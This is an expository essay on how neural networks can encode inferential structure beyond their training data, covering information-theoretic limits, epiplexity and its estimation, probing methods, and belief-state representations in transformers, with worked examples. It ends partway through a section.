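# Why neural networks can encode more inferential structure than their training data contains

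## What does it mean for a network to contain more than its training data?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Engineers supply examples, and a training procedure gradually changes the numbers until the program's outputs fit them. Trained networks can often answer questions that none of the examples answered, and researchers who look inside them sometimes find an ordering or a map that nobody put there. This seems to conflict with the standard theorem in information theory that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source. Whether it does depends on what "more than the data" means, and people use the phrase in at least four different ways.

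### The parts of a network

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, which normally stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes to turn an input into an output, so they change with every input. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Training sets the embeddings along with the other weights. A representation of an input or an entity is a set of numbers inside the network that stands for it.

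Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built in layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, explains how each layer updates the model's state. Attention modules carry information from one position in the text to another, a second kind of module transforms the information at each position, and both add their output to what is already there. The state at any layer is therefore the starting embedding plus everything the layers so far have contributed.

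Language models get most of their training from next-token prediction. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. The penalty is one bit if that probability was one half, and zero if it was one. It doesn't directly measure truth or reasoning. Finetuning is a further, usually much shorter round of training that starts from an already trained model.

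A model can use a fact stored in its weights, because the training texts contained it, or a fact in the prompt, the text it receives along with the question. Where the fact comes from can greatly affect what the model infers from it. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers on rankings of seven images, asking only about neighbours in the ranking. When one ranking stayed fixed throughout training, so that the weights could store it, the network also ordered pairs it had not been trained on, and did better the farther apart the two images were in the ranking. When each example instead had a new ranking, with its neighbouring pairs supplied in the prompt, the network learned to find the matching pair and copy the answer, and it did not extend the ranking to other pairs. Questions about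 neighbours did not require it to do so, but it could learn to if its training included questions about distant pairs.

Models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model might write that Swift was born in 1989 and then that Camilo José Cela won that year's prize, or it might name Cela immediately. Evans calls the immediate answer out-of-context reasoning because the steps don't appear in the text. If the model had not memorised the answer, it carried out those steps either while computing the answer or earlier, during training.

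### Six towns on a line

Suppose six towns, A to F, lie along a railway, and someone trains a network on five facts: A is next to B, B is next to C, and so on up to F. These facts cover only five of the fifteen possible pairs of towns. But anyone who assumes that no other towns are next to each other can work out the order of the towns, though not which end comes first, and the number of stops between any two of them. For example, C and F are three stops apart, and A and F are five stops apart.

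The proviso about the whole line is needed because the data could have left out a track from F back to A, in which case the line would be a ring and A and F would be neighbours.

Two different networks could fit these data perfectly. One is a lookup table with five rows, which gives no answer for C and F. The other assigns the towns positions 1 to 6 and subtracts them, so it can answer all fifteen pairs from six numbers. The training penalty covers only the five pairs in the data, so it cannot favour either network. Why, then, would training produce the one with positions?

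A network trained only on comparisons between neighbours sometimes does encode something very like the full order. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers with about 50,000 weights on a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items. The training questions covered only neighbouring items, and each came with the answer to which item ranks first. With 15 items, there were 28 training questions and 182 that the network never saw. The network answered questions about neighbours correctly almost at once, but took longer to get distant pairs right. As its accuracy on distant pairs rose, its embeddings moved from a random scatter into a line that followed the hidden order, with a correlation of 0.96 between an item's place on the main axis and its true rank. Both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs then decayed as training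 went on. Singh took all measurements when accuracy on distant pairs peaked, which makes the result look stronger but hardly accounts for the line.

### Four senses of "more"

The ten missing distances go beyond the training data in the sense that a theorem goes beyond its axioms. They are entailed consequences, meaning statements that follow logically from the training data (here, with the proviso) but do not appear in it. One example is that C and F are three stops apart.

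Prediction can also require a procedure that nobody needed in order to produce the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A mystery writer can pick the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model that has to predict the culprit's name when it is revealed must infer it from the clues. If the model does this well, it contains a skill of detection that the writer may never have used. The extra content here is a procedure, whereas in the railway case it was a set of statements.

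A network can also draw conclusions that its training data suggest but leave open. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) finetuned language models on facts about invented people. If the people who live in a certain place also speak French in the data, and the model then learns only that Raul lives there, it tends to conclude that Raul speaks French, which is a sensible guess. But if the data pair the place with a programming language, the model tends to conclude that Raul codes in Java, which it has no good reason to infer. The researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them, counting the top place as 0. For Llama-3-8B, the expected answer had an average rank of 0.00 when the link was the real one between cities and languages, and between 0.63 and 1.18 for four made-up links, so the model learned the made-up links too, though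 a little less firmly.

People also say that a model goes beyond its data when it outperforms the people who produced the data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and another on games between players rated no higher than 1300. Both models reached a rating of about 1500, but only when the researchers made them choose the most probable move nearly every time. A model that samples moves in proportion to their probabilities imitates the whole mixture of players, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, such a mixture cannot beat its best member. Always choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote, in which the other players outvote one player's blunders. This explanation assumes that the players make different mistakes. A third model, trained on games between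 players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

Unlike the others, this last sense compares the network with individual authors. A majority opinion is already present in the pooled games, and anyone could find it by counting. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with simulated experts. Each expert had only a fifth of the facts right, with errors scattered at random, but a model trained on the writings of 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Averaging out noise is different from drawing a conclusion, but the paper also describes how a model can surpass every author by drawing one. One expert supplies half of what a question needs, a second supplies the other half, and the model combines them. The answer is then beyond any single author but still entailed by their combined writings.

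### Where the extra could come from

Researchers have proposed five sources for the extra structure.

- Computation: drawing out what data imply takes work, so a network that has done some of that work can offer things that an observer with little time could not get from the raw data. (Finzi and colleagues measure learnable structure of this kind with a quantity they call epiplexity, the length of the best model of the data that an observer with limited computation can use.)
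- The demands of prediction: a low penalty may be out of reach without machinery, like the detective's, that played no part in making the data.
- Inductive bias: every learner tends to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and this preference fills in whatever the data leave open.
- Stored consequences: training may leave the conclusion itself in the weights, as when embeddings line up in the order of the towns, an arrangement that Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, call geometric memory.
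- On-demand inference: the weights may hold only the facts from the training texts, and the network joins them when somebody asks.

These five ideas address two different questions. Computation, prediction and inductive bias are possible explanations for why a network would acquire the extra structure. Stored consequences and on-demand inference are alternative accounts of when the network works out a given conclusion, which is a narrower question. Asked about C and F, a network with stored positions subtracts 3 from 6. A network that infers on demand has to step from C to D to E to F, and A and F would presumably be harder for it because the chain is longer. Subtraction is also a computation, but the positions count as stored consequences because no facts remain to be chained. The same network could use stored consequences for some questions and on-demand inference for others.

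### Encoding, using and being right

Claims that a network "has" some structure often conflate three things that need separate evidence. The philosopher Harding (2023) distinguishes them in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. For activations to represent a property, they should carry information about it, the system should use that information for its task, and it should be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

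The usual test for encoding is a probe, a simple model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as a town's position, from a network's activations. Probes can mislead, because a flexible enough probe will find nearly anything. For example, if the embedding of each of the six towns has 32 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit any ordering of the towns, including a false one. Barez and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Only the gap between the two counts as evidence that the activations held the property. Researchers can also test the probe on items left out of the probe's own training.

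Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to intervene, for instance by copying activations from one input into the processing of another and checking whether the answer changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that the two methods can give different results in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, a swap did change the answer, although probes recovered little of the count there. An unchanged answer does not prove that the network ignores the information, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

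Correct answers do not establish that a network has learned the right structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the paths accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then finetuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet. The forces implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on the slice of data used. Geerts and colleagues' image rankings revealed a simpler shortcut. The network that received its pairs in the prompt beat chance on some unseen pairs, namely those that included the top or bottom image. An image that appears with only one neighbour must be at an end, which is enough to place it above or below everything else. On the railway, A and F also each occur in only one pair, so a network could appear to have learned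 the whole line when it had learned only which stations are at the ends.

Wrong answers also don't show that the structure is missing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares two drivers in Toronto. One has a good map but lines up its compass rose backwards, and reliably gets lost. The other has a map that is accurate only for the highways, and does fine as long as the trip stays on them. The paper uses this example to object to Harding's third criterion, because success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. The objection seems correct, but accuracy still needs a separate check. A network could encode the line of six towns, use it for every answer, and still be wrong to put A and F five stops apart, because there was a track from F to A that nobody mentioned.

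## If processing data cannot add information, where does the extra come from?

A network that learns five facts about a railway and can then answer all fifteen questions about it seems to have gained information from nowhere. Two theorems limit what it can have gained. Both are correct, but they seem to conflict with what networks do because neither accounts for how long a calculation takes.

### Two limits on processing

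Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The Shannon entropy of a random quantity X, written H(X), is the average of log₂ 1/P(X), where P(X) is the probability of the value X takes. It is the lowest average penalty that any predictor of X could achieve. The mutual information I(X;W) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about another quantity, W.

Now let W be some part of the world, X the data that somebody collects about it, and Y anything that somebody makes from X without consulting W again. According to the data processing inequality,

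I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

For a neural network, X is the training data and Y is the trained weights. The inequality holds because anyone who has X could make Y from it, so Y can't contain any information about W that X doesn't. This is still true if training involves random choices, as long as they are unrelated to W.

Six towns can lie along a line in 360 different orders, if an order and its reverse count as the same. If all of these are equally likely to begin with, the uncertainty about the order is log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits. The five facts about neighbours remove all of it, and so does the full list of fifteen distances, so both carry the same 8.5 bits about the railway. By this measure, the network that stores positions contains exactly as much information about the railway as the five-row lookup table.

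The inequality matters most where the data leave a question open. A network cannot determine from the five facts alone whether an unmentioned track joins F to A. If networks of some design still tend to guess right about such tracks, the knowledge must have come from somewhere else, such as engineers who chose the design because it suits railways.

A similar limit holds for individual strings of data, where no probabilities come in. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops, in some fixed programming language. For any computable transformation f,

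K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on x. The bound holds because we can print f(x) by passing the output of the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f, and c covers the few instructions that join the two programs. If x is a training set and f is the entire training procedure, including its random seed, then f(x) is the trained network. The network's shortest description is therefore hardly longer than the data plus the training code, even if its weights take up far more disk space.

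### An observer with unlimited time

Entropy measures uncertainty about which possibility is true, and Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Neither measures the computation needed to rule out possibilities or run the program. For example, only one pair of primes fits the product of two large primes, so the entropy of the pair is zero once the product is known. The pair's Kolmogorov complexity, given the product, is also close to zero, because a short program can find the pair by trying every divisor. But finding the two primes can take vastly longer than multiplying them.

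So both theorems describe an observer (a person or program that tries to predict the data) with unlimited computation. Such an observer knows everything the data entails as soon as it has the data, so it could learn nothing from a proof, a solved puzzle or a table of distances.

A pseudorandom generator shows how far this is from any real observer's position. The generator is a short, fast program that stretches a small random seed into a long string that looks random. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million, there are at most 2^128 possible outputs, one for each seed, so the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of any particular output is at most about 128 bits plus the length of the generator.

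An observer with unlimited computation could run the generator on every seed and discard each one whose output disagreed with the bits seen so far. After slightly more than 128 bits, only one seed would almost certainly remain, and the observer could use it to predict the rest of the million bits. But a computer that tested a billion billion seeds a second would need about ten trillion years to test them all. If there is no much faster method, a realistic observer can do no better than guess, so each bit adds one bit of uncertainty. For that observer, the string has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that stays unpredictable to someone with limited computation.

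Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a generator that stretches k random bits to n bits, the time-bounded entropy of the output lies between n − 2 − nε(k) and n + c, where ε(k) is the largest advantage any efficient test has in distinguishing the output from true randomness. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of its input length. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, and it describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it gives no guarantee about any particular 128-bit generator.

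A deterministic program can therefore turn 128 bits of unpredictability into nearly a million for an observer with limited time. This works only because the generator is easy to run but hard to invert. If a transformation has a short, fast inverse, the observer can undo it and apply the model it already had for the original data, so the total can rise by little more than the length of the inverse program.

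### Separating structure from noise

The million extra bits are noise to the limited observer, who can learn nothing from them. An account of what networks gain has to separate learnable structure from noise and limit the observer's computation. Several older ideas do part of this.

In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, the number of steps a nearly shortest program needs to produce a string. It roughly measures the computation already done to produce that string. A table of perfectly solved chess endgames has a short description (the rules of chess and a search procedure) but takes a long time to compute. Depth measures that time, but not how much a learner could take in from the table.

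Moshe Koppel's sophistication, also from 1988, does measure structure. It splits a nearly shortest description of a string into a general pattern and the details that identify that particular string, then measures the length of the pattern. But the programs involved have no limit on running time, so something that looks complex can have a very simple pattern that no real observer could use. Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit to the definition doesn't solve this, because a short, general-purpose interpreter with a timeout could then serve as the "pattern" for every string, leaving everything else in the details.

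*A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to an observer with limited computing power. It redefines entropy as the lowest average penalty for predictions that any model in a permitted family can achieve, such as all models that run fast enough. Processing can then add information. For example, decrypting a message makes its contents usable to a reader who could not have broken the code. Finzi and colleagues object that this definition limits the computation used to run the model but not the computation used to find it. The measure also captures only what remains unpredictable, not what the model had to contain to predict the rest.

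Their own definition starts from the programs P that can, within a time limit T, both calculate the probability of any possible dataset and generate samples. Each program gets a score,

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term, |P|, is the program's length in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. In this term, P(X) is the probability the program assigns to the data X, and E is the average over the values X could take. Let P* be the program with the lowest score, or the shortest such program if several tie. Then the epiplexity of the data is S_T(X) = |P*|, and their time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

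Adding a rule to the program lowers the sum only if the rule saves more bits in recording the data than it takes to write down. X normally stands for a whole dataset, and a rule that saves too few bits to be worth including for a hundred examples may save enough for a million, so epiplexity typically grows with the amount of data. A million fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity and a million bits of time-bounded entropy. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator resembles the coin flips on both measures. Allowing more time can never increase the sum of the two parts, but it can move bits from one part to the other.

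The definition averages over possible data because any single fixed output of the generator is easy to model. A short, fast program could contain the 128-bit seed and print the string exactly. The string is unpredictable only when the program is chosen before the seed.

None of this breaks the data processing inequality. The inequality limits how much information the weights can contain about W, whereas epiplexity measures the length of the program a computationally limited observer needs to predict X well. A network can encode a long program of this kind and still contain no more information about the world than its training data does.

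### Measuring it in networks

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Counting the bits in the weights would overstate how much a network has learned, since a huge network trained on three sentences has learned almost nothing. They describe the training run instead, because anyone who repeats the run will get the same network.

One way to do this is prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network. The sender encodes the next piece of data using the network's current predictions, both of them train their copies on that piece, and they repeat this until the data run out. The receiver now has the data and the trained network, and the total number of bits sent is the area under the training loss curve. To isolate the network's share, the researchers subtract what the same data would have cost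 if the finished network had been available from the start:

|P| ≈ Σ (log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)).

Z_i is the data at step i, P_i is the network at that step, and P_M is the finished network. Suppose the loss is 8 bits per token over the first million tokens, 4 bits over the second million and 3 bits over the third, and the finished network's loss is also 3 bits. The estimate is then 5 + 1 + 0 = 6 million bits. The estimate is small for both random and trivial data, because the loss never falls on random data and falls almost immediately on trivial data.

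The subtraction is a rule of thumb. Each total is only an upper limit on a true description length, so their difference need not be an upper limit on the difference between the true lengths. The identity that would justify subtracting the totals can also fail when programs have a time limit.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method that never encodes the real data. A teacher network trains on the real data, while a student network trains only on samples it generated itself. At each step the student generates a numbered series of candidate samples, and the sender picks one so that the picks follow the teacher's probabilities. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen sample. The receiver has the same student and random number generator, so it can recreate that sample and train the student on it.

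Each step takes roughly KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q is the teacher's distribution and P is the student's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's samples using the student's predictions. If the two networks agree, almost any candidate will do and the message needs very few bits, however unpredictable the samples are, so the method avoids counting noise. The total over all steps is the length of a real code for the student. In practice, researchers draw the samples directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, without sending any messages, because encoding them could take impossibly long.

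Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that requential coding also has limits. It describes the student and not the teacher, and the total never goes down, so it includes things the student learned early and later forgot. Finzi and colleagues found that prequential estimates were typically several times larger than requential ones, although the two methods mostly agreed on which datasets had more structure. They used requential coding to estimate the epiplexity of datasets of 5 billion tokens, with networks of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the highest estimate, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise to the networks, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

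These numbers depend on the network as well as the data. When Qiu and colleagues compared networks at the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes, even though the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Prequential coding also takes the architecture, optimiser and initialisation method as given (*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, 2026), so the estimate leaves out anything that these already favour. Epiplexity is defined as a static quantity that does not depend on how learning is carried out, as described in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026), but the available estimates all come from particular training runs.

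### Three almost identical programs

Cellular automata provide a clean test of whether computation alone can create something to learn. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 256 possible rules.

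Finzi and colleagues used rules 15, 30 and 54 on rows of 64 cells. They trained transformers with 1 to 9 layers to predict the row 48 steps after a given starting row, and they estimated both quantities for a dataset of 100 million output tokens. The starting row completely determines the later one, so the Shannon entropy of the later row given the starting row is zero under all three rules. The programs that generate the data differ only in an eight-bit rule number.

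| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular and easy to reverse | Falls almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Does not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Irregular, with recurring patterns | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The estimates clearly separate the three rules, which the classical measures do not distinguish. Rule 54 is the interesting case because the networks kept learning more from its output, even though a tiny program generates it.

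However, the result doesn't fit the definition as neatly as it seems to. Running any of these rules directly takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates for each row, which is far less arithmetic than even the smallest of the transformers does on the same row. The definition allows any program that meets the time limit. The best program for rule 54 is therefore a short simulator that never makes a mistake, and with that program both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy would be very small. The same goes for rule 30. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one architecture as a source of error and expect it to matter little in most cases, but here it accounts for nearly the whole effect. (In a further experiment with rule 54, a network that wrote out the intermediate rows did appear to find the short solution, once it had enough compute.)

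The paper mentions a way around this, which is to restrict the definition to models that a given architecture and training method can reach. Under that definition, the experiment shows that three programs of practically equal length leave very different amounts of structure in a transformer. This is arguably the more relevant finding for predicting what a network will contain. But rule 54 then has high epiplexity only for transformers that predict the final row directly, not for limited observers in general.

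The result also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to financial markets and considers a risk model that trains on the output of a crisis simulator. If the model gets only the simulated prices, it may have to learn the mechanisms of a crisis, such as forced selling that drives prices down further. If it also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given the code can fall sharply.

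### Chess games in two orders

If structure depends on how hard a prediction is, then changing the order of the data should change how much a network learns from it. Shannon entropy, however, doesn't depend on order. If X is the moves of a chess game and Y is the final position, then H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

This equality can fail when computation is limited. Finzi and colleagues prove this for one-way permutations, which are reversible scramblings that are easy to compute but hard to undo. The data are harder for an efficient observer to predict when the scrambled version comes first, and the gap between the two orders grows faster than any fixed multiple of log n, where n is the input length.

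No such proof exists for chess, but the situation is similar. A network that reads the moves first can work out the final position by updating the board after each move, while one that reads the final position first has to predict moves that could have led there. Finzi and colleagues trained networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on Lichess games in both orders. With enough compute, putting the board first raised both the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity. At small compute budgets the difference disappeared, probably because the networks had learned only surface statistics that are the same in either order.

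They then finetuned a 10-million-parameter network from each group on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. One task was to solve difficult chess puzzles, and the two networks did about equally well. The other was to judge which side was ahead and how far, using nine categories based on scores from the chess engine Stockfish. On this task, the network trained with the board first was clearly more accurate, although its original training data had been harder to predict.

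The theory predicts this result, but the difference in format could also explain it. Each example in the evaluation task was a board followed by its category. The board-first network had been trained throughout to read a board and predict what came next, while the other network had only seen boards after the moves that produced them. The board-first network's advantage disappeared on the puzzles, which consisted of moves. Its better result could therefore come from practice at reading boards, from more structure, or from both. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to compare datasets that both put the board first but differ in epiplexity.

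### Does more structure mean better transfer?

Finzi and colleagues suggest that data with higher epiplexity should tend to produce networks that do better on unfamiliar tasks, because the networks acquire more structure they could reuse. They stress that this isn't guaranteed, since epiplexity measures how much structure a network absorbs and not what the structure is about.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this hypothesis "largely untested" and test it on language models. Two of the researchers also worked on the original paper. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of five kinds of text, including scientific papers, code and Wikipedia, using 15 billion tokens for each. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity did better on average across seven tasks, with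 a correlation of 0.88. But that correlation is based on only five points, with a p-value of 0.05, and the five kinds of text differ in many other ways. For example, web pages might prepare a model for these tasks better than medical papers do simply because they are more similar to the tasks.

A better test is to change the mixture of training data deliberately. Su and colleagues built a method that forecasts how the loss on each kind of text will fall, then draws more from the kinds expected to add the most epiplexity. They compared it with no selection and with ADO, an existing method that also uses forecasts of the loss. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average scores on ten tasks were 43.3% with the new method, 42.8% with ADO and 42.2% with no selection. For models with 124 million parameters, they were 39.5%, 39.4% and 38.7%. Each figure averages three training runs, with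 standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.5 points. Selecting for epiplexity thus seems to help a little, but at the smaller size it was no better than ADO, which was not designed to select for it. When the researchers trained a text generator to produce data with high epiplexity, the differences from other generators were small compared with the variation between runs.

These methods also maximise an approximation, and a network can score well on an approximation without learning anything useful. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) examines a different approximation of epiplexity, which gives a network a higher score for spreading information across many directions in its representations. The paper proves that two representations can have the same score even when a simple classifier is always right using one and no better than chance using the other.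 This flaw in the approximation does not refute epiplexity, but no single number for the amount of structure can show whether that structure is relevant to a given task.

### How much the theorems establish

The proven results are much stronger for noise than for structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that a deterministic program can greatly increase time-bounded entropy, as the generator does. For epiplexity, they prove only that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), some datasets of n bits have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n.

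The proof is a counting argument. Take a family of pseudorandom functions in which an m-bit key selects the function, and let the data consist of a random input followed by the function's output. Each short program can predict the data well for only a tiny fraction of the keys, and there are too few short programs to cover all of them. So for at least one key, the best program must be longer than log m bits, but the argument gives no way to identify that key. A program that stores the key needs about m bits, so the epiplexity could be anywhere between log m and roughly m bits.

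Logarithmic growth is extremely slow. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. By contrast, Finzi and colleagues derive a formula for the epiplexity that networks would reach on a large dataset if compute were no obstacle, assuming that their loss keeps falling along the usual trends and using the prequential rule of thumb:

S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1 − β).

D is the number of tokens in the dataset, and β and D₀ are constants that describe how quickly the loss falls as training data increase. With the values used for language (β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion), a trillion tokens would have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. Almost all of the structure that researchers attribute to real data is therefore estimated from training runs, not proved by a theorem.

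The theorem also doesn't show that a model can need more structure than the process that made its data, because the key was already part of that process. Finzi and colleagues think it likely, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit on how far a dataset's epiplexity can exceed the length of the program that generated it, even if the observer has more time than the generator. Their evidence comes mainly from experiments in which a network must infer what the generating program left out of the data, or predict many steps of a simple process at once.

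## Why can predicting data take more structure than generating them?

A program that generates data can use all its earlier choices, including those that don't appear in its output. A program that predicts the same data has only the output so far and must infer the hidden choices. Like the reader of Sutskever's mystery novel, the predictor can therefore have a harder task, even when both programs contain the same rules.

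### Three states and seven beliefs

A hidden Markov model is the standard model of a generator with hidden states. It is always in one of a fixed set of these states. At each step, it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the Zero-One-Random process, which has three hidden states. In S0 it emits a 0 and moves to S1. In S1 it emits a 1 and moves to SR. In SR it emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability and returns to S0. The output repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and the generator only has to track which of the three states it is in.

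An observer who starts reading partway through doesn't know the state. The best they can do is to maintain a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens seen so far. Write the belief as a row of probabilities, η. Each token x has a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, if it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the observer's new belief is

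η' = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1),

where the final 1 is a column of ones. The numerator keeps only the possibilities that fit x. The denominator is the probability the observer had given to x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer begins with a belief of 1/3 in each state and then sees a 1. The process can't have been in S0. If it was in S1, it certainly emitted a 1 and moved to SR, which contributes a probability of 1/3. If it was in SR, it had an even chance of emitting a 1 and moving to S0, which contributes 1/6. Dividing both by their total of 1/2 gives a belief of 1/3 in S0 and 2/3 in SR. If a 0 follows, the process either moved from S0 to S1 (1/3) or from SR to S0 (half of 2/3, which is also 1/3). These are equally likely, so the belief is now 1/2 in S0 and 1/2 in S1.

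This last belief gives a 0 and a 1 equal chances of coming next, as the starting belief did, but the two beliefs lead to different predictions one token later. If the next token is a 0, an observer who had already seen 1 and then 0 knows that the process is in S1, so the token after that must be a 1. An observer who had seen nothing before that 0 would give a 1 a probability of only 2/3. A predictor that merged the two beliefs because they agree about the next token would do worse on the token after it.

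Continuing in this way gives seven different beliefs:

| Tokens seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These beliefs and the transitions between them form another hidden Markov model, called the mixed-state presentation in computational mechanics, a theory of what optimal prediction requires. The predictor therefore needs seven states, compared with the generator's three. Four of the seven occur only near the start, because the observer is certain of the generator's state after two or three tokens and stays certain.

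### A fractal inside a transformer

In other processes, such as Mess3, the observer never becomes certain of the hidden state. Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens. Every state can emit every token and move to every other state, so no sequence of tokens rules out any state. The observer can arrive at infinitely many different beliefs. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs of an ideal observer form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

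Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 from up to ten earlier tokens. They then used linear regression to estimate the ideal observer's belief from the 64 numbers in the transformer's residual stream after the last layer. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. The training data contained no hidden states or beliefs, yet the regression recovered the fractal in fine detail.

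A regression on 64 numbers can fit a pattern by chance, so the researchers ran controls. When they assigned the same beliefs to the wrong inputs, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle. When they fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the fractal still appeared and the error was similar. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

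In Mess3, however, different beliefs also lead to different predictions of the next token, so the fractal might reflect only those predictions. To check, the researchers used a process called Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the beliefs themselves (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² of 0.31).

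The RRXOR result is somewhat weaker evidence than the fractal. The full arrangement of beliefs appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers. They expected the last layer to lack it, because distinctions that don't affect the next token are no longer needed there. But joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many numbers to fit with, and the controls they report are for Mess3, not RRXOR.

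The task also did not force the network to store beliefs in a form that a linear regression can read. A transformer with hand-chosen weights had already predicted RRXOR perfectly without storing them that way. So the finding that ordinary training produces the linear form comes from experiment and does not follow from the theory.

### Is it extra if the generator determines it?

One objection is that the generator determines the whole fractal. Anyone who has the matrices for Mess3 can compute any belief with the one-line formula above, so a program that predicts Mess3 perfectly is hardly longer than one that generates it, even though the predictor can be in infinitely many states. Epiplexity counts program length, so by that measure predicting Mess3 takes almost no more structure than generating it.

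The objection is right about Mess3, where the predictor adds only more states and one procedure, updating a belief, that the generator never runs. But the update formula has to account for every possible hidden state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the amount of hidden information. The exact calculation may then take too long, and a predictor with limited time will need another method.

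Finzi and colleagues built two experiments on this idea. In each, a generator makes random choices, prints only some of them, and then prints the result of a simple calculation that uses all the choices. This is easy for the generator because it has them all in memory.

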